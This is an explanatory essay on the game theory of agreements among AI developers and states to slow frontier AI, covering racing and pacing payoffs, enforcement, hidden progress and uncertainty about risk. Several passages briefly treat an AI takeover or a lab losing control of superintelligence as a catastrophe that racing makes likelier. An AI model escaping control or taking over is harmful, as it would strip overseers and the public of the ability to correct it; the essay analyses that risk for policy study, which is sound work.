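# Partial control: why agreements among AI developers or states secure only limited outcomes

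## What it means for an agreement to have partial control

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that the development of the most capable AI systems should slow down, and several added that one company could not bring this about alone. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, of which Anthropic, the company he runs, could take only one by itself. On 30 November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked for common industry standards, so that a company that spends longer on testing does not lose ground to faster rivals, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

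An agreement has partial control over an outcome when it governs some of the actions that determine the outcome, but not all of them. A party is an actor that has accepted the agreement. An outsider has not accepted it, but the outsider's actions affect the outcome all the same. In shorthand:

outcome = f(parties' covered actions, parties' uncovered actions, outsiders' actions, chance)

An agreement controls only the actions it covers, only for the parties that accepted it, and only as far as those parties follow its text.

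Suppose three companies promise not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power. The agreement limits the size of their training runs but not their research into better algorithms. In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) compared such a cap to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. A fourth company that didn't sign can still train whatever it likes, and someone may accidentally make a discovery that nobody planned for.

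People tend to ask for outcomes, but the parties to an agreement can promise only what they themselves will or won't do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. No developer can guarantee those limits by signing an agreement, because the capability of the world's most advanced system depends on everyone who is building one.

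### Four limits

An agreement's control depends partly on who joins, because any actor left out remains fully free to affect the result. Amodei sorted his three steps by the actors each one needs. Anthropic could take the first step, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, needs the other leading companies in democratic countries and some help from governments. The third also needs authoritarian governments.

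An agreement may cover only some forms of an activity. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned its parties from conducting nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left them free to test underground.

**What the parties can see.** *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express in September 2026, argued that the test ban left out underground tests because states could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but not underground ones. The columnist thought AI would be even harder to monitor, because a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei's evaluators are meant to address this by working inside the companies with an employee's access. This solution is incomplete so far, because the companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of the promised access,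 partly to protect intellectual property, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

**What the parties can punish.** On 29 September 2026, the leading American developers signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Two months later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement. A signatory that broke the accord would have faced bad publicity and perhaps little else.

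Membership and coverage determine how many of the relevant actions fall inside the agreement, while visibility and punishment determine whether parties keep their promises about those actions. These limits also affect each other. Parties are reluctant to promise what they cannot check in a rival, so poor visibility reduces coverage, as it did in 1963. It also weakens punishment, because even a heavy penalty has little effect if nobody can show that a violation took place.

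### Why a party might break its word

Rodriguez said that no company wants to slow down first, even if they all think a slowdown would make AI safer, because every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us work out exactly when this happens.

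Suppose two developers can each race, developing AI capabilities as fast as possible, or pace, holding them back so that safety work can keep up. A payoff is a number for how much a developer values a result, counting profit, safety and everything else it cares about. If both pace, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one races while the other paces, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If its rival paces, a developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had paced. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium,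 since either developer could move from 3 to 5 by racing instead.

Talking beforehand does not help here, because the two can sign a promise to pace without changing any of the four payoffs. Defection means acting against an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it, and in this game each side still does better by defecting.

If the penalty for racing is more than 2, pacing becomes the better choice for a developer whether its rival paces or races. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. A fine of 4 that a violator pays only half the time averages 2, which leaves a developer facing a pacing rival indifferent between pacing and racing.

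With more players, the same problem takes the form of free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without sharing the burden. Suppose there are five developers. Pacing takes 3 from a developer's payoff, but each developer that paces makes the world safer, which adds 1 to the payoff of all five, itself included. If all five pace, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If only four pace, each of them gets 4 − 3 = 1, while the fifth gets 4. The fifth developer therefore has reason to support the agreement but not to join it. With three members, the members gain nothing, and with two, they are worse off than if they had not signed.

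Within a country, the usual cure is a government that compels everybody. Amodei made this argument for American AI companies in a second essay, in a line VandeHei and Allen quoted: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The universe in question stops at the border, or at least at the reach of the country's courts and markets. Among states there is no higher authority that can force a government to keep a treaty, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. (They mean the missing government, and the word does not imply chaos.)

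An agreement without such an authority has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it given what the others will do. In game theory terms, the promised conduct must be a Nash equilibrium of the game the parties face after signing, including any penalties they can impose on each other. The agreement to pace fails this test in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It may pass if the parties expect to meet again, because each can respond later to a rival's defection.

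### Two other games

Not every rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, and small changes in the payoffs alter what an agreement can achieve. The table uses the same four numbers throughout.

| Payoff to a developer when | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| both pace | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| it races and the rival paces | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| it paces and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |

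The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here a developer that expects its rival to pace does better by pacing too, which brings 5 rather than 3, while one that expects its rival to race does better by racing. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and an agreement to pace is self-enforcing once each developer trusts the other to pace. If the rival paces with probability p, pacing brings 5p on average and racing brings 3p + (1 − p), so pacing is better whenever p is above one third. The obstacle is doubt about the rival, which inspections or a visible first step can remove without any penalty for racing.

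In the game of chicken, the worst result for both developers is that both race. Each wants to race if the other gives way and to give way if the other races. A promise about which of them gives way is therefore self-enforcing, while a promise by both to pace is not. But the self-enforcing promise leaves one side with a payoff of 5 and the other with 1, and the two may never agree on who gets which.

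A weak penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. If racing in the first game carries a penalty of 1.5, racing against a rival that paces brings 3.5, which still beats the 3 from pacing. But racing against a rival that races brings −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from pacing. This is a simple case of partial control, because the penalty is too small to make both developers pace but large enough to make one of them do so.

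People's statements often don't make clear which game they think they are in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Thezvi wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if and only if it included all relevant parties. A yes would fit the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt equally well, since the two games differ in whether a developer would still want to race once everyone else had stopped. A no would mean that no amount of enforcement could make a pause worth signing.

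Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act on safety individually (TimesLIVE, *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears*, 2026). His position fits none of the three games. If he is right, pacing is the dominant strategy and agreements are unnecessary. OpenAI's experience suggests that he is at best partly right. In September 2026, after a security failure, the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models without any agreement requiring it to, but it later said that the pause had hurt it competitively.

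### Five developers, four signatures

Partial control lies between two things that people confuse with it, total failure and mere delay. Some invented numbers help to separate them.

Suppose five developers are each about to release a very capable system. Without further safeguards, each system has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Safeguards would cut the risk from each system to 1%. Four developers sign an agreement to hold their systems back until the safeguards are ready, and the fifth declines.

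If the four comply and the fifth carries on as before, the chance of an accident falls to 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.9), or about 14%. If all five complied, it would be about 5%. The agreement therefore has partial control. It removes most of the danger an agreement could remove, and most of what remains comes from the developer it does not bind.

Total failure means that the agreement does not improve the outcome. This happens if the four developers sign it and then ignore it, which leaves the total chance of an accident at 41%. It can also happen when all four comply, if the fifth developer, with the market to itself, hurries and cuts corners until its own system has a 40% chance of causing an accident. The total is then about 42%, slightly worse than with no agreement.

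The result is mere delay if the four wait three months and then release the same systems with no better safeguards. Once all five systems are in use, the chance is back at 41%. Amodei said he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 for a similar reason. The models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two, spent on making models safer, could greatly reduce the risk. His company, Anthropic, then put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage that The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quoted, he called that delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers seldom have more than a few months' lead on one another. The sacrifice is certainly substantial, but it achieves more than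 delay only if the model Anthropic eventually trains is safer than the one it would have trained in November.

How much control an agreement has also depends on the outcome in question. The same agreement among four of five developers that cuts the risk of an accident by two thirds has little effect on the date when anyone first builds a system of a certain capability. How far the agreement can delay that date depends on lead time, meaning how long the nearest outsider needs to reach the capability the parties have now. If the fifth developer is three months behind and keeps up its speed, a year-long pause by the other four delays the date by about three months.

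### A strong thesis and a weak one

The strong thesis is that agreements among rivals cannot bind. No higher authority can compel the parties to comply, so they keep a promise only as long as it suits them and act as they would have without it. According to the weak thesis, agreements bind within limits. Parties change their conduct, and accept some disadvantage in doing so, where an action is covered by the agreement, visible and punishable. The outcome changes to the extent that it depends on that conduct.

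Amodei hopes for only a limited outcome from a deal with China. He compared a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, which reduced the damage a war could do but left each side able to deter the other (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The signatories did not think those treaties had eliminated the possibility of nuclear war.

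The prisoner's dilemma seems to support the strong thesis only when players meet once and cannot punish each other, and few real rivals are in that position. Records of compliance cannot settle the matter either. States that stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1963 kept the treaty, but they would also have kept it if they had already planned to move their tests underground for their own reasons. Better evidence against the strong thesis is a party giving up something it demonstrably wanted when it could have gained by defecting. The weak thesis is in doubt if the parties behave no differently from comparable outsiders on the points they promised to observe and could check.

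The weak thesis is easier to defend than the strong one because almost any result can be described as control "within limits". It is worth testing only if it predicts that agreements will fail where actors have not joined, where the text omits an action, where rivals cannot observe conduct, or where nobody can punish violations. If agreements regularly fail even when all the relevant actors have joined, the terms are clear, and the parties can detect and punish violations, then the strong thesis is closer to the truth.

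## Whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma

Much of the strong thesis's appeal comes from the claim that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to pace development is worthless unless breaking it carries a penalty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because the incentive to break out and the fear that others will are too great. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that quotes him at length, argues that the race is closer to a stag hunt. The two sides disagree mainly about four premises, rather than about logic: how much the winner gains, how likely a disaster is, whether it would strike everyone, and what the parties themselves believe about the first three.

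To tell the games apart, it is enough to know whether a developer would race if its rival paced itself and whether it would race if its rival raced.

| If the rival paces, a developer prefers to | If the rival races, it prefers to | Game |
|---|---|---|
| race | race | prisoner's dilemma |
| pace | race | stag hunt |
| race | pace | chicken |
| pace | pace | restraint dominates |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma only if both developers would rather pace together than race together. If both would rather race together, game theorists call the game deadlock, and neither would gain from an agreement to pace.

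A race that ends badly for both sides can still be a prisoner's dilemma. Critics who deny that AI competition is one therefore have to show that a developer would hold back if it knew its rival was holding back.

### The first models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first well-known formal model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. Teams give up more safety when they are more hostile to each other and when more of them compete. They also give up more when they know how far their rivals have got, because a team slightly behind can then see what it would take to overtake.

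*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that help companies cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains if everyone cooperates, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain from exploiting others' restraint, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. The last four correspond to the four payoffs of a two-player game, and trust matters most when that game is a stag hunt.

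### A prize for the winner and a cost for everyone

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) weigh the prize of the race against its danger in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND. They consider two countries that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline speed or accelerates by moving resources away from managing risk.

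The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country whose rival stays at the baseline therefore prefers to accelerate if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the higher chance is worth 16. If c is 10, a country gets 66 by accelerating alone and 60 if both stay at the baseline, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 25, accelerating alone brings only 51, so each country stays at the baseline as long as it expects the other to do so. The game is then a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call by the more general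 term "coordination game".

Restraint never dominates in this model, even if c stands for human extinction. Once one country accelerates, both suffer c in full. The other country can then accelerate without adding danger, which restores its chance of winning to 50%. This result comes entirely from the assumption that one reckless country produces all of the risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second reckless country made a catastrophe more likely.

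They also assume the cost falls on both countries equally. Suppose c is 25 for one country, but the other expects to bear only 10 because it can shift some of the harm abroad. The second country will accelerate, and its rival, which would have preferred to hold back, will then accelerate too. Mutual restraint holds only if both countries are exposed to the disaster, even when restraint would leave the world as a whole better off.

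AI also earns money before anyone reaches AGI. In another version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and the countries collect returns on their investment in the meantime. A country gets C per round if both stay at the baseline and F if it accelerates alone. If each country picks one speed and keeps to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

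In the stag hunt above, c is 25. If p is 0.9, the left side is (1/9) × (16 − 25), or −1, so restraint lasts only if accelerating alone earns less than 1 extra per round. A country that expected to earn 2 extra per round would race even if it thought the danger outweighed the prize. This applies at least as well to companies, which win customers with every new model and so have a reason to hurry even if they don't believe in a winner-takes-all future.

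### When the prize and the danger grow together

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the military advantage superintelligence would bring, usually given as a reason to race for it, is a reason not to. The paper accepts two premises that advocates of a race rely on: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about their own survival. A state that expects its rival to gain that advantage then has good reason to attack before the rival's project is finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Even without an attack or a loss of control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as they could a foreign enemy.

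RAND's model allows the prize to grow while the danger stays the same, which Katzke and Futerman argue is impossible for a technology this powerful. They illustrate their argument with a game in which each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs to fit their argument, so the one in nine figure is not an estimate.

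Another of their examples shows how a state can prefer mutual restraint and still build. The United States believes developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States builds because 10% is less than 20%. It would wait if an agreement brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

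Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt one premise at a time. They start with the payoffs as those who favour a race see them. Both sides get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then argue that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including an AI takeover and nuclear war, and they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that races alone still gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced.

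They next argue that a lead in AI may not allow one country to dominate the others, since progress may be too gradual for any single step to be decisive and rivals can steal models or sabotage projects. They therefore reduce the lone racer's payoff to 3. A developer that is sure its rival will hold back is now indifferent between racing and holding back, but racing is still the safer choice if it has any doubt. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation brings further benefits, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. The result is the stag hunt from the previous section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

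A lone racer that cuts corners can also lose control of its AI, so the risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe should lower the payoff for racing alone (4) as well as the payoff when both sides race (2). If the payoff for racing alone falls below the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), there is no dilemma, and the argument needs no assumption about the benefits of cooperation. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the winner's advantage being decisive, because a rival would otherwise have less reason to start a war over it, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it is decisive. An advocate of racing would have to hold that the advantage is large enough to be worth racing for, but not so large as to provoke an attack.

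### Holding back while the rival races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) finds that restraint could be the best choice against a rival that races, if losing control of superintelligence were bad enough. In the paper's model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and C measures how bad losing control is on the same scale, so a C of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

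Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 in the model). A state that races against a pausing rival then has about an 82% chance of winning. Under the paper's formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

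Restraint can dominate here, unlike in RAND's model, because only the winner's precautions matter. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and it would win safely. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%. But the state also gives up most of its chance of winning, so restraint can dominate only if the disaster is almost nine times as bad as winning is good.

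A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser of a safe race gets 30% as much as the winner, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Agreements are harder to secure between unequal rivals. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states behaved alike, and C is 2. The leader pauses regardless of what its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and has little reason to add a risk of disaster. The laggard races either way, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. More trust won't help, since the laggard races even when it is certain that the leader has paused. An agreement would need to offer the laggard something besides safety, such as a share of the benefits, or threaten it with a penalty.

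### How likely a disaster has to be

The forum post reduces the problem to a single formula. Let q be the chance that whoever wins the race loses control of its AI, W the value of winning safely and D the harm done by a disaster. Losing to a rival whose AI stays under control costs W, and if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A developer that races alone can then expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is worse than 0, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, once

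q > W / (W + D)

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. The formula gives a threshold of 50% if a disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero". It concludes that, by the lab heads' own estimates, an agreement with China should be possible, at least as far as game theory is concerned.

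That conclusion depends on how much the decision-maker values victory. A commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence might let people live more or less forever, which could matter a great deal to an ageing head of state or chief executive. For someone who thinks a disaster is only twice as bad as victory is good, the threshold is a 33% risk of disaster, and few of the people in charge have publicly put the risk that high.

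Ash also worried about being left helpless if the other side wins. The harm from losing is not in the formula, so it cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much the parties have to trust each other. If W is 10, D is 90, q is 20% and the harm from losing is 10, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. With a harm of 30, the threshold rises to 62%. Two governments that dread defeat may therefore keep racing even though both would gladly stop.

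### A race in which firms can change speed

In most of these models, each player chooses once between racing and pacing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. The paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and examines when firms that care only about profit would do so without government help.

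Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the firms. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may increase as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

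Before any disaster, firm i earns

profit = exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β.

Suppose that the firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed g without any risk, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). For every unit of current profit, this future is worth

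1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms face a hazard. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard, λ, as the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing one. Racing is then worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing pays at least as well as racing when the denominator of the first fraction is no larger than that of the second, which simplifies to

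λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the growth that the firms give up together by advancing at speed g instead of speed 1. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, the hazard has to be at least 0.02, which is roughly a 2% chance of disaster a year if the model measures time in years. With a discount rate of 0.10, pacing is worth 12.5. Racing is worth 14.3 if the hazard is 0.01, also 12.5 if it is 0.02, and 11.1 if it is 0.03.

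Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, these firms can sustain mutual restraint whenever they prefer it, because pacing is an equilibrium under the same condition that makes it better for them than racing. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, so the leader can keep its advantage only by racing forever and facing the full hazard.

Racing can be an equilibrium too. A firm whose rival always races can't slow the rival down by pacing, so it gives up its own growth at the rate α and gets no relief from the rival's progress. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only under a stricter condition:

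λ > (1 − g)α

If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this threshold is 0.05. Below a hazard of 0.02, then, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.02 and 0.05 both are. Above 0.05, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't. (These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold, not on how the firms got there.)

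The middle region works much like a stag hunt, and the gain from racing that sustains a race there can be very small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leading firm can race or slow down until its rival catches up, and the rival will race either way. Per unit of the leading firm's current profit, slowing down is worth 0.3396 and racing is worth 0.3448. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep it racing, even though both firms would earn more if they both paced.

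Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. It weakens the reason to pace by making racing less dangerous, but it also reduces what firms sacrifice by pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two thresholds from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.008 and 0.02. More patient firms are also at least as likely to pace, because they care more about the later years and the hazard may keep rising in a race.

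If the firms begin far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth during which their existing systems are still dangerous. Past a certain distance, they prefer to keep racing, even if they would have paced at the threshold. The 2% figure also depends on the example's modest growth. If racing together doubled both firms' profits every year, and they discounted the future even faster, the hazard would have to reach about 0.35, a 29% chance of disaster a year, before pacing became more profitable. However, the example counts only the firms' lost profits in a disaster, and executives who also care about what happens to everyone else would pace at a lower hazard.

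### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the game described so far, each firm knows exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a model and when it releases it. The rival first sees the model at release, which is also when the model starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly begins to race now builds up a lead throughout the lag before its rival can respond, and the rival may never catch up.

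If the hazard is too low for pacing to be worthwhile, pacing cannot be sustained, however short the lag. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag. Between these cases, if the hazard always stays below that threshold, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag. The table applies their formula to the numbers above, assuming a constant hazard.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
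|---|---|
| below 0.02 | none |
| 0.021 | 5 months |
| 0.025 | 2.2 years |
| 0.03 | 4.8 years |
| 0.05 or more | any |

When the danger barely justifies pacing, a few months of hidden work are enough to undo the pacing. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would shorten the delay in detecting such work, and the paper mentions them as one way for firms to commit to openness.

This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. But in their model each team chooses a level of safety once, so it can use the information only to work out how much risk it needs to take to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and the sooner they notice it, the less the rival gains. Openness about capabilities probably helps only if the parties can still react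 to what they learn.

### Agreeing on the danger

In all of these models, the parties know how great the danger is and agree about it. The two countries in RAND's model share one assessment of the risk. Unlike real developers, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety threshold lies.

In experiments reported in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate to prevent a disaster when they don't know what threshold will trigger it. Participants in groups of ten could each pay into a common effort, and every member lost money if the group's total fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 units, while others knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200. Fear of the disaster was generally enough to make people cooperate when they knew the threshold,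 even if they were unsure how much the disaster would cost them, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know it.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each of ten players loses 15 in a disaster and gives up 1 for each unit of effort they contribute. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the group has reached 149, the next unit saves its contributor 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to its contributor and 1.5 to the group. The group would gain from the extra unit, but no player wants to contribute it, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

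In a second set of experiments, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the uncertainty about where the line lay. When the range was narrow, groups often avoided the disaster. Beyond a certain width, members free rode and the groups almost inevitably crossed the line. The results suggest that some kinds of uncertainty are much more harmful than others, but we can't use them to estimate how much uncertainty an AI agreement could survive, because the experiments used small sums of money and a disaster that was certain once a group fell short.

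AI researchers disagree about how likely a disaster is. According to Roussel and colleagues, median forecasts often put the chance of human extinction at around 5%, but in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that cooperation is possible even when the harm a disaster would do is uncertain. Disagreement about where the danger begins may be a greater obstacle. If nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, each developer can assume, usually correctly, that one more model probably won't reach it.

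Setting a limit in an agreement can help only if the parties believe that the danger starts near that limit. A developer that thinks the danger starts much higher will believe it can safely make progress beyond the limit.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have taken the danger more seriously since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the new safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they can't show how bad a government thinks a disaster would be relative to how good victory would be. In the paper's model, governments race if they think a disaster would be one and a half times as bad as victory is good, and pause if they think it would be nine times as bad.

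The participants in the experiments shared the same uncertainty, but rival developers may not. Two developers might agree that a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory is good, which makes the forum post's threshold 10% for both. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%, the first would pause if the other did, but the second would race in any case. Knowing this, the first races too, although it would have preferred that both pause. Since developers cannot observe what their rivals really believe, even two worried ones may each suspect that the other would race regardless.

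## Punishing defection when the parties meet repeatedly

Developers that doubt each other's intentions can still cooperate if each can punish the other for defecting. Punishment is impossible in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the game ends once both have chosen. But AI developers choose again with every training run, so if one races this year, its rival may retaliate by racing next year.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets T = 5 if it races while its rival paces, R = 3 if both pace and P = 1 if both race. Now two developers play this game repeatedly, and each follows the grim trigger, which means it paces until the other races, then races forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one period later. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period is worth 2.7 now.

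A developer that always paces gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that defects gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The numerator is what the defector gains at first, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the punishment begins. Two developers that value the next period at least half as much as the present one can therefore keep an agreement to pace without a government to enforce it.

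### When the rival notices late

That condition assumes the rival responds in the very next period. If it takes L periods to respond, the defector gets 5 in each of them and 1 afterwards. Averaged over the whole future, with later periods counting for less, this comes to 5 − 4δ^L per period, compared with 3 for pacing. The condition becomes

δ^L ≥ 0.5

With δ at 0.9, cooperation survives a lag of six periods (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If a period is a year, defection would benefit a developer only if it could race in secret for more than six years. Ordinary impatience therefore poses little threat to an agreement with these payoffs.

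The chance that the race will end is a bigger threat to cooperation. Suppose the race has a 30% chance of ending for good in each period, perhaps because a government takes over both projects, and that nothing the developers did before then matters afterwards. A punishment planned for the next period has only a 70% chance of happening, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Cooperation then survives a lag of one period but not two.

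| Chance per period that the race ends | Effective discount factor | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 6 periods |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3 periods |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2 periods |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1 period |
| 50% | 0.45 | none |

Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities has the same logic, although the firms in their model choose a speed continuously and the danger itself gives them a reason to pace themselves.

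### A lead that ends the race

In the table, the end of the race favours neither developer. It is worse for the agreement if the defector can end the race by winning it. Let w be the chance that racing alone for L periods gives the defector a decisive and irreversible lead, after which it gets 5 in every period and its rival can do nothing about it. Pacing then holds only if

(1 − w) × δ^L ≥ 0.5

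With δ at 0.9 and a lag of one period, the agreement survives if w is at most 44%. With a lag of six periods, the limit is about 6%. If w is above 50%, the agreement fails however patient the developers are, because a patient developer also cares more about the permanent prize. A decisive lead in AI would presumably be worth more than 5 per period, which would lower all these limits.

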